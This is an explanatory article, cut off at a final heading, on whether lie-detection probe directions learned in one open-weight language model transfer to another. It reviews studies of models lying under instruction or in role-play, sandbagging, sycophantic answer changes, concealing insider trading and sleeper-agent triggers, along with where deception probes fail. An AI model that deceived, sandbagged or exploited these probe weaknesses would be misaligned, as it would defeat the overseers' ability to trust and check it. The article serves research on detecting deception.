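# Does a lie-detection direction found in one open-weight language model work in another?

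## What a lie-detection direction is and what transfer means

A lie-detection direction is a line through a language model's internal states along which true text separates from false text, or honest replies from deceptive ones. Researchers find it by running labeled examples through the model, recording the numbers it computes along the way, and fitting a simple classifier to them. This approach is appealing because a well-told lie reads like any other answer. It requires access to the model's parameters (its weights), so this research mostly uses open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, whose weights anyone can download.

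New open-weight models come out often. If a direction learned in Llama also worked in Qwen, nobody would have to collect and check labeled lies again for every release. It would also suggest that separately trained models encode truth in similar ways. But the answer depends a lot on what the direction measured in the original model and on what counts as "working".

### From a sentence to a score

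A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. For each list, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. A token's list after a given layer is called its activation (or hidden state) at that layer.

In LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed the model one statement at a time and kept only the activation after layer 12 at the statement's last token. They chose layer 12 because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there. They chose the last token because Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had swapped activations between a true sentence and a false one and found that swaps at the end of the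 sentence affected whether the model labelled it true or false.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction is an arrow in that space, so it is also a list of 4,096 numbers. To score a sentence, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this projection as *w*·*h*, where *w* is the direction and *h* is the activation. A linear probe is essentially a direction, with a cutoff added if a yes-or-no answer is needed.

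Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of 4,096. Let the direction be (0.6, −0.8, 0).

- "The city of Paris is in France" has the activation (2, −1, 5). Its score is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0 × 5 = 2.0.
- "The city of Paris is in Poland" has the activation (1, 2, 5). Its score is 0.6 × 1 + (−0.8) × 2 + 0 × 5 = −1.0.

With a cutoff at zero, the probe classifies the first sentence as true and the second as false. The third number, which may relate to Paris, is 5 for both sentences and does not affect the probe's result.

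The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true sentences score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and −1.0. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but ranks them in reverse. The main direction that Bürger and colleagues found has an AUROC of 0.98.

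AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cutoff. If every score in a new model were ten points higher, the AUROC would be the same, but the old cutoff would be useless. Anyone who deploys a probe has to set a cutoff. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for instance, set it where the probe would wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary samples.

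### False sentences, wrong answers and lies

A model might read the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in a document, or give it as an answer because it learned the wrong fact in training. Neither case is a lie. The model is lying if it gives the same sentence as an answer even though it answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks in a neutral way.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. Let *S* be what the model states, *B* what it believes and *T* the truth. The model is inaccurate when *B* differs from *T*, and it lies when *S* differs from *B* and it makes the statement to get someone to accept *S*. A lie can therefore be true. If a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney but says "Canberra" to mislead someone, it has lied, and a detector of false sentences would miss the lie.

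Much of the work on probes leaves intent out of the definition of a lie because intent is very hard to establish in a language model. Instead, a lie is a statement the model makes that contradicts what it otherwise shows it believes. Nobody can look up a belief directly, so researchers infer it from the model's answers. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, add two indirect questions when the fact is a yes-or-no matter, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) draws five answers from the model in its default role as a helpful assistant. It counts any contradiction of that default belief as a lie, even when the model is playing a flat-earther on request.

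Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a belief measured in a neutral conversation may not hold in the one under test. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. In role-plays from the MASK benchmark, by contrast, one request to stop role-playing almost always made the model return to its real identity. Gemini's claim to be Qwen therefore looks more like a changed belief than a lie. This objection is probably weaker for capital cities, but it still applies.

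The training data decide which of these properties a direction can capture, and the datasets differ more than their names suggest.

Marks and Tegmark have the model read sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of them false. The label records only whether the sentence is false. They exclude answering questions correctly, deceiving, and following an instruction to answer wrongly, which they treat as different things. The model asserts nothing when it reads these sentences, so whether the resulting direction also reacts to lies has to be tested separately.

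**Questions with ready-made answers.** TruthfulQA is a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the model reads each question together with a true or false answer from the benchmark's list, so they are still testing sentence falsity rather than the model's own truthfulness. To capture the model's own mistakes, researchers have to let it answer and then mark the answers.

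In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to isolate wrong answers that aren't lies by training two copies of GPT-2, a small older model. One learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and the other, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. A measure of how spread out the activations are was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for the first model's lies than for the naive liar's identical errors. The control is a good idea, but the evidence is thin because only the lying prompts contained the trigger word, and Nyoma notes that the measure also depends on prompt length. The length-matched replication used a different model and had no naive liar.

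Some datasets instruct the model to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) contrasts a plain question about the capital of Australia with the same question after the words "Tell a lie". If the model answers the plain question correctly, its other answer contradicts its belief, so these data contain lies. However, the instruction also reveals the label. In a well-known variant by Zou and colleagues, as von Klinski and colleagues describe it, the same true facts follow an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be untruthful. The classes differ only in the instruction, and neither contains a false sentence. Other datasets give the model a character with a motive to deceive, which removes the direct order but still involves role-play.

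Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes with simple questions such as 7 + 6, instructing the model to answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong format with an incorrect answer in the right one. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, well below chance. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on the main role-play test. So most of these "truth" and "lie" probes reacted strongly to whether the reply followed the instruction, including the ones trained only on plain factual statements.

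Researchers do conflate these properties. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests one probe recipe on honest versus deceptive role-play and on true versus untrue TruthfulQA statements, and describes both as detecting false statements. Both tests are useful, but a good score on one isn't evidence about the other. A direction that tracks falsehood or obedience in one model will at best track the same property in another.

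### Four claims that go by the name of transfer

Researchers learn the direction in one model, the source, and test it in another, the target. People use "transfer" for at least four different claims.

*Copying* means that *w* from the source model works unchanged when used to score the target model's activations. This is impossible if the two models' activations have different lengths. Even if the lengths match, there is no obvious reason why the 17th number in one model's activations should correspond to the 17th in the other's.

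*Mapping* means that the direction works in the second model after it is translated through a map between the two models' activations. The map is fitted by running both models on the same ordinary text and predicting one model's activations from the other's. The text must carry no truth or lie labels. Otherwise the map could learn the distinction from the labels, and the result would be wrongly attributed to the source model's direction.

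*Retraining* means that the same method works when it is fitted again in a new model. Bürger and colleagues call their finding universal in this sense. They report a similar two-dimensional truth subspace in Gemma, LLaMA2, Mistral and LLaMA3 models, fitted in each model on that model's own activations, and take this as support for the idea that advanced models converge on similar representations. But retraining needs labeled data for every target model, and it does not show whether the direction in Gemma would have helped to find the one in Mistral.

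*Reading* means using the source model to detect lies in text that the target model wrote. The probe still scores the source's activations, now while the source reads the target's text, so it has no access to the target's internal representation of what is true.

Only copying and mapping apply a direction learned in one model to another model's activations, so the question of whether a direction learned in Llama works in Qwen is about these two methods.

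### How independent is independently trained?

A successful transfer means little if the target model was derived from the source model. Under the strict criterion in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), two models are independent if their training started from separate random initializations, regardless of their training data. In practice, this means that developers pretrained the models separately and derived neither from the other. The paper's tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models.

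Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truth Stays in the Family* why a test of transfer has to rule out shared descent between models. They scored each attention head (a small component within a layer) by how well its output separates truthful answers from hallucinated ones in a given context. The scores for the language model Vicuna-7B correlated at roughly 0.51 to 0.64 with those for the image-reading LLaVA models fine-tuned from it, even when the two sets of scores came from different datasets. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was 0.04 to 0.08. The similarity between Vicuna and its descendants is unsurprising because fine-tuning had barely changed their weights.

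Choi and colleagues read the low correlation as a sign that independently pretrained models do not share truthful heads. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models could contain much the same heads in a different order and still show no correlation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against transfer by copying than against transfer by mapping.

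Two models that start from different random weights can also be related through their training or design. Their developers may use much of the same public web text, nearly the same architecture, or fine-tuning conversations generated by the same older model. Shared text may matter for truth in particular. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Telling the two apart helps predict what comes next, and the toy model learned to separate them linearly. If something similar happens in large models, two of them could develop comparable truth directions because they learned from similar text.

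The independence of two models is therefore a matter of degree. Someone who only wants a working detector may not need to know why the transfer succeeded, at least until they use it on a model trained on very different data, but the reason should matter a lot to anyone who takes the success as evidence that neural networks in general converge on truth.

### Retention

A transferred probe needs a fair comparison, and the natural one is the probe that the target's own labeled data would have produced. Sadeghi and Becker measure how much of that probe's above-chance AUROC survives:

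retention = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and retention is 0.85, the transferred probe's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.90. A retention of 1 means the transferred probe is as good as the target's own, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Retention is negative if the transferred probe tends to rank honest examples as more deceptive than lies.

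Retention can be misleading unless both AUROCs are reported with it. In the example just given, the native probe puts 3 in 100 true-false pairs in the wrong order and the transferred probe 10 in 100, so the error more than triples while retention is still 85%. Sadeghi and Becker note that retention values cluster near 1 when the target's own probe is close to perfect, and they also report *d′*, a measure that stretches the scale near the top. On that scale, the same transferred probe keeps only about 68% of the native probe's separation. Retention can also be high when both probes are poor. If the native probe's AUROC is just 0.60, a transferred probe with a retention of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.59, which is not much better than chance (0.5).

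## Finding the direction in the first model and testing it there

Before trying a direction in Qwen, researchers have to find it in Llama and check that it detects lies there, including kinds of lie absent from the training data. A direction that fails this check in Llama would be of little use in Qwen.

### Choosing the texts, the token and the layer

The procedure starts with two sets of texts that ideally differ only in honesty. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on instructions to be honest or dishonest and another on characters with a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. In both cases, the prompt can reveal the label. The DolusChat dataset avoids this by pairing each prompt with both a truthful and a dishonest reply.

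Every token has its own activation, so researchers have to pick one or combine several. For a single statement, they usually use the last token. For chat replies, von Klinski and colleagues use the special token that closes the model's turn, because it is identical in every example and carries little meaning. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of the reply. For another type of probe, researchers add the question "Did you lie?" after the reply and use the activation at the model's yes or no.

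The layer is usually somewhere in the middle. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to use a layer about 44% of the way through each model, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the highest average in every model.

That is reassuring only for new examples of the same kind. On a different kind of lie, a probe can work at one layer and fail at another. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on honest and dishonest instructions in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested it on replies in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question it could answer. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Choosing the layer with the best score on held-out training data doesn't reliably solve this. For one of the older probes, that rule would have picked layer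 4, so von Klinski and colleagues used a separate role-play dataset and chose layer 22. Picking the layer that works best on the lies being tested uses the test labels and makes the result look better than it should.

### Computing the direction

The simplest method is the mean difference. Let μ₁ be the average activation for the true or honest texts and μ₀ the average for the false or deceptive ones. Then

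Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This direction runs from the center of one group of activations to the center of the other. It doesn't account for how widely each group spreads. If activations vary a lot along some axis for reasons unrelated to truth, such as topic, that variation adds noise to every score.

The regularized discriminant corrects for the spread:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Sadeghi and Becker then rescale the result to length one. Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary along each axis, and how the axes vary together, among texts with the same label. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a positive number the researcher chooses. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the direction along axes where these activations vary widely.

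When λ is very large, Σ_W has almost no effect and the result points along the mean difference. As λ gets smaller, the correction for spread gets stronger. At λ = 0 the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the scores. Researchers usually can't compute it, because Σ_W has several thousand rows and columns and they estimate it from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse.

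An invented example with two axes shows the effect. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on both axes, so Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class the variance is 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, and the axes vary independently.

- The mean difference weights both axes equally. If the scores are bell-shaped, its AUROC is about 0.75.
- With λ = 2.125, the average of the two variances, the direction is proportional to (1/6.125, 1/2.375), or roughly (0.16, 0.42). The AUROC rises to about 0.86.
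- With λ = 0 the direction is (0.25, 4), which almost ignores the noisy axis, and the AUROC is about 0.93.

λ = 0 looks best in the example because the variances are treated as known exactly. With few examples, some axes will by chance appear to have almost no spread, and a small λ will put far too much weight on them.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the model. The average variance per axis is about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so they express λ as a multiple of that average. This choice also matters when the probe is used in a second model.

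Most probes in this literature come from logistic regression, which models the chance that a text is true as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It chooses w and b to fit the labels as well as possible. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, and there is enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions can separate the training examples perfectly, and logistic regression with only a weak penalty on large weights tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore draw conclusions only about w_λ, not about trained probes.

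Logistic regression is more flexible than the mean difference, but it doesn't always generalize better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two on eight datasets of correct and incorrect answers in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. When the training data included examples from those same datasets, logistic regression classified 79% of LLaMA2-7B's test examples correctly and the mean difference 72%. When the training data came only from other tasks, logistic regression classified 69% correctly and the mean difference 70%. In Mistral-7B, the figures on new tasks were 72% for logistic regression and 77% for the mean difference. The mean difference loses less accuracy on new tasks, probably because it has less freedom to fit the quirks of a dataset.

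### New kinds of lie in the same model

The best-known results are encouraging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested their Llama-3.3-70B probes on role-played deception, a simulated trader concealing insider trading, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, even though the training data were much simpler than the tests.

An independent replication on smaller models got very different results. It used the same three test sets with five Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion weights, and each probe was trained on one set. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same set but 0.468 on the other two sets. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score sandbagging lower than honest answers, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Flipping the sign of these probes would give a usable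 detector, but nobody would know to flip it without labeled examples of sandbagging.

This doesn't refute the Apollo result. The replication used different training data, and the small models were given replies written by the 70-billion-weight model, so the lies weren't their own. The role-play set also contains free dialogue while the sandbagging set contains multiple-choice answers, and a probe could easily detect that difference.

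Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.3-70B itself, mostly with lies the model had produced. They trained one probe on each of six datasets and tested each probe on all six. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset results were below chance. Using a larger model therefore isn't enough to make a probe work reliably on other datasets.

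A linear probe is a very simple detector, and one might hope that a more flexible one would generalize better. Two studies suggest otherwise.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies from the reply's text, its word probabilities and the model's activations. They trained a separate detector for each of four models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, using only lies that the model had been told to tell. With the most data and the fullest access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on this type of lie and 0.67 on new types. On one new type, where the model changes its usual answer after the user mentions a harmful purpose, the Llama and Mistral detectors did no better than chance. More training data made the results on new types slightly worse on average, which suggests that the detectors were fitting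 more closely to the instruction to lie.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole Gemma-3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie. They set up 12 situations that induce lying, including sandbagging and sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user), and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. They trained each detector on half of the lie types. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the original model whether the reply was a lie.

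Transfer between lie types mostly followed surface similarity. A detector trained on replies in which the model denies being able to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model again claims or feigns inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Some of the gap may come from the labels. Another language model reviewed them and changed about a quarter, and the remaining examples may not all be lies. But mislabeled examples can't easily explain why the same detectors did so well on the lie types they were trained on.

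Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gives more direct evidence of what such a probe detects. He instructed four Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely, but they answered correctly anyway in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples. In the two models where he checked, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. So it was detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. On MASK, where the model isn't instructed to lie, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.147 in the largest model.

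Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. In the 27-billion-weight model, the AUROC fell to 0.485 on average. After he added four of the styles to the training data and switched to a different layer, it was 0.983 on the other four. Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, because the original probe already scored 0.921 on those four styles at the new layer. The added training data contributed the rest, so narrow training data, which Kumar concludes had caused the collapse, is only part of the explanation.

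### Role-play

Role-play makes it hard to say what a lie detector should detect, because a character's beliefs can contradict the model's own. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies. They had three models answer simple factual questions as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a member of the Party in Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, including the ordinary assistant's correct answers.

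In Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the nine versions of existing probes tested separated the assistant's answers from the characters' answers, and six of those seven had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The probes could have done this by recognizing the prompt, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt.

To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the character prompt. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on role-play fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819. A probe trained on plain facts written as chat replies barely changed, going from 0.899 to 0.885.

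The second test is designed to expose probes that track likelihood or obedience rather than lying. When the prompt calls for a flat-earther's answer, a true answer is unlikely and ignores the prompt, so such a probe will rank the answers backwards. *How High Is 0.6?* checks for another shortcut by measuring how well wording alone predicts the labels.

Von Klinski and colleagues then changed the training data by adding yes-or-no questions, with an instruction to give the wrong answer, to a set of simple true and false facts. They trained the probe on both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one, so obeying the instruction no longer meant telling the truth. In Llama, the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on the first role-play test and 0.976 on the second. Its AUROC never fell below 0.900 in the two Gemma models.

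This is the most promising result for finding a direction worth transferring. The probe is still a single logistic regression, so the older probes failed at least partly because of their training data. But the test covers plain facts in single replies, so it doesn't show that the probe would catch a model that hides what it can do or tells a kind of lie the researchers didn't think of.

### One truth direction or many

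These failures feed a dispute over whether a model has a single truth direction at all.

Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model may have a single direction that separates true from false statements across many tasks. They called the flat boundary at right angles to this direction a universal truthfulness hyperplane. A LLaMA2-7B probe they trained on TruthfulQA classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each.

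An accuracy of 70% is well above chance, but "universal" is a strong word for it. The models didn't generate most of the wrong answers themselves, so these probes concern factual correctness more than lying. The probes' inputs combined outputs from attention heads in several layers, so the result is not a direction in one layer's activations.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model contains some directions that separate truth from falsehood in many domains, others that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain will pick up a mixture of these. If it fails in other domains, a general direction may still exist, because the training data did not distinguish it from the narrower ones.

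The researchers tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its own answer to a science or math question because a supposed expert preferred another. The probes also scored near chance when the prompt asked for false statements and the researchers counted true ones as lies. A probe for falsity should rank those examples in reverse, so this result suggests that the probes were not consistently tracking either falsity or the researchers' definition of lying.

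When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. This shows that a single direction can separate all of these types, but not that it would detect a type missing from its training data, which a lie detector needs to do in practice. Al Zami and colleagues tested this by training on five datasets and testing on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. But Hopkins and colleagues got no improvement from combining lie types. Variety seems to help when it breaks up a misleading pattern in the data, as the disobedient true answers did in the role-play study, and adding more datasets may not do that.

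Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Their alternative takes the covariance of the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in cross-domain AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The high figure isn't very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe will also be good. But it shows that two directions can be quite different as measured by ordinary cosine and still rank the same texts in nearly the same order.

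Kumar rejects the idea of a single direction, arguing in part that one direction captures only some of the signal. In four Gemma 3 models, a single direction gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five directions gave at least 0.91. However, the single direction in this test was the first principal component, the line along which the activations vary most regardless of the labels. There is no reason to expect that line to separate lies from honest answers. Logistic regression on the full activations also produces a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same dataset.

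His better argument is that probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another, with AUROCs from 0.15 to 0.87. Ying and colleagues reasonably answer that failed transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a direction that works on both. The evidence fits a model with some general truth directions that most training sets fail to isolate. It is still unclear whether one of them covers the lies that matter most.

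### The same recipe in several models

Many of these studies repeat their experiments in more than one model. Liu and colleagues found that training on varied data also produced working probes in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. Ying and colleagues reproduced their main findings in smaller Llama and Qwen models. All of these results involved retraining on each model, so they show only that the method works in several models, not that a direction found in one transfers to another.

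Suppose a Llama probe and a Qwen probe both score 0.95 on the dataset they were built from. If lying and following the prompt always go together in that dataset, one probe could be detecting falsehood and the other obedience, and you couldn't tell from the scores. Shared data can also cause the same failure in several models. When probes built from role-play data rate sandbagged answers as more honest than honest ones in five models, the most likely cause is something about the role-play and sandbagging datasets, which all five share.

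Repeating the method in another model does not always work either. Al Zami and colleagues had four models play deceptive and honest characters, and in each model subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The resulting direction generalized better than ordinary single-dataset probes in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In Qwen it did worse, with an average AUROC of 0.453 against 0.559 for the probes. Qwen had stayed fully in character in only 28% of its replies, so the researchers rewrote the prompts and raised that to 69%, but the AUROC was still only 0.469.

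Liu and colleagues reused one model's probe in another without refitting it. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 6 percentage points, but the second model was a fine-tuned copy of the first.

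## Copying the direction without alignment

Copying the direction unchanged is the simplest test of transfer. It often works when one model was derived from the other, but there is no reason to expect it to work between two independently trained models. Anyone who gets a good result from a copied direction should therefore first check whether the models are related.

### Unrelated models

A direction can't be copied unchanged into a model whose activations contain a different number of values. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used models whose activations contain 3,584 numbers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5,120 (Qwen2.5-14B and 32B). A direction from the Llama model is 1,024 numbers too short for the two larger Qwen models.

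Equal widths don't solve the problem because, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, two models also differ in their bases, the sets of axes along which they lay out their activations. In fact one can rotate all of a model's axes without changing its output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with four-bit numbers, relies on this. Take a block that reads an activation h and computes

h + W_out f(W_in h)

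where W_in and W_out are weight matrices and f is a nonlinear function. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ = I. Replace h with Qh, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The block now computes

Qh + Q W_out f(W_in QᵀQh) = Q(h + W_out f(W_in h))

The function f receives the same numbers as before, and the result is a rotated version of the old one. Models also rescale their activations between blocks. Most current open-weight models do this with RMSNorm, which divides each activation by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change lengths. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model using it therefore has to be rewritten first. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same rotation must be applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output head. The rotated model then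 gives exactly the same answers as the original.

A model's behavior therefore doesn't determine its axes, and there is no reason to expect two developers who start from different random weights to end up with the same ones. Training may not treat all axes alike, since trained models have a few coordinates with very large values. But that doesn't imply that both models represent truth in the same coordinates.

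In an invented example, two models each represent a statement as two numbers. In model A, the first number records whether the statement is true and the second records its topic. Model B's representations are model A's rotated by a quarter turn, so its first number records topic and its second records truth. Model A's truth direction, copied into model B without alignment, would therefore measure topic.

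| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| "Paris is in Poland" (false) | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |
| "Seven is more than five" (true) | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |
| "Seven is less than five" (false) | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) |

In model A, the direction (1, 0) scores the true statements at 1 and the false ones at −1, so its AUROC is 1. In model B, the same direction scores both statements about Paris at −3 and both statements about numbers at 3. It separates the statements by topic instead of truth, and its AUROC is 0.5 if ties count as half. The true and false statements are still perfectly separable in model B, but along the direction (0, 1).

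In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually meet at an angle within two degrees of 90, so a quarter turn is close to the typical case. A copied direction can still get an AUROC of 0.4 or 0.6 by luck on a particular dataset, so a tester should compare it with many random directions before drawing conclusions from the result.

There is little published evidence on copying a direction unchanged between unrelated models, probably because researchers don't expect it to work. One example comes from Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Tsatsos recounts that directions that detected the trigger worked across sleeper agents built on the same base model but not across different base models.

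### What descendants inherit

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the axes largely keep their meaning. The attention-head scores of Choi and colleagues give an idea of how much truth-related structure survives. For each head, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the head's output at the last token of an answer. The head's Truth Score is the probe's average accuracy on held-out examples in five-fold cross-validation.

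Vicuna-7B has 1,024 Truth Scores, one for each of the 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Choi and colleagues compared models by correlating the scores of heads in the same position. When they probed both models with matching datasets, the correlations between base models and the image-reading models built from them ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. With different datasets, the correlations were lower but still far above the near-zero correlation between Vicuna and Mistral. Related models also had more similar attention-head weights. The average difference was about 0.03 between Vicuna and the LLaVA models built from it, and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

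A Truth Score shows where in a model one can train a good probe. Choi and colleagues trained new probes in every model, so a high correlation doesn't show that the base model's probe would work in the descendant. The labels also record whether an answer fits a given passage, not whether the model is lying. The scores may not belong to individual heads, either. The appendix describes reading the activations after the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads, and then cutting the result into 32 pieces. If they did this, every piece contains contributions from all the heads.

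Choi and colleagues also used the base model's scores to amplify high-scoring heads in models derived from it. With scores from LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna's accuracy at telling factual answers from hallucinated ones rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, but guessing would give about 50%. Recall also rose, from 9% to 69%, so the amplification may mostly have changed how often Vicuna gave each verdict.

### The alignment test on Vicuna and Mistral

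If unrelated models differ mainly in their axes, rotating one to match the other should reveal the similarity. Choi and colleagues tried this with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Each head's probe is a list of 128 numbers, so each model supplies 1,024 lists. They paired the probes by layer and head number, centered them and scaled each to length one. They then computed the rotation that brings Vicuna's probes as close as possible to Mistral's, which is a Procrustes map. If the rows of X_A and X_B are the two sets of probes,

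X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ and R = UVᵀ

where the first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations (or reflections) and a set of stretches, and R is the map. They scored Mistral's heads with the rotated Vicuna probes and correlated the results with Mistral's own Truth Scores. The correlation was 0.10 before the rotation and 0.31 after it. They conclude that the two families partly share truthfulness but express it in different bases.

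The test is flawed because it uses the same probes the map was fitted to. Mistral's probes came from labeled Mistral data, so the map carries information about those labels. It would pull Vicuna's probes towards Mistral's even if the models had nothing in common.

Random data gives an idea of how strong this pull is. For 1,024 pairs of unrelated random lists of 128 numbers, the best rotation from one set to the other raises the average cosine between partners from 0 to about 0.30. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.31, but that is a different quantity, so the closeness is a coincidence. Still, a probe that points partly along Mistral's own probe will tend to do better on heads where Mistral's own probe does well, and that alone could produce a positive correlation.

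Choi and colleagues do not report either of two checks that would help settle the matter. The first is to fit the map on half of the heads and test it on the other half. The second is to refit it after shuffling the pairs, which shows how much correlation the fitting creates by itself.

The test could also miss a real similarity. Pairing heads by number may match heads with different functions, and a single rotation can't be expected to line up all the heads, because each has its own 128 axes. So although the rise to 0.31 is only weak evidence for a shared encoding, such a low figure isn't evidence against one.

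### Whether the direction itself survives fine-tuning

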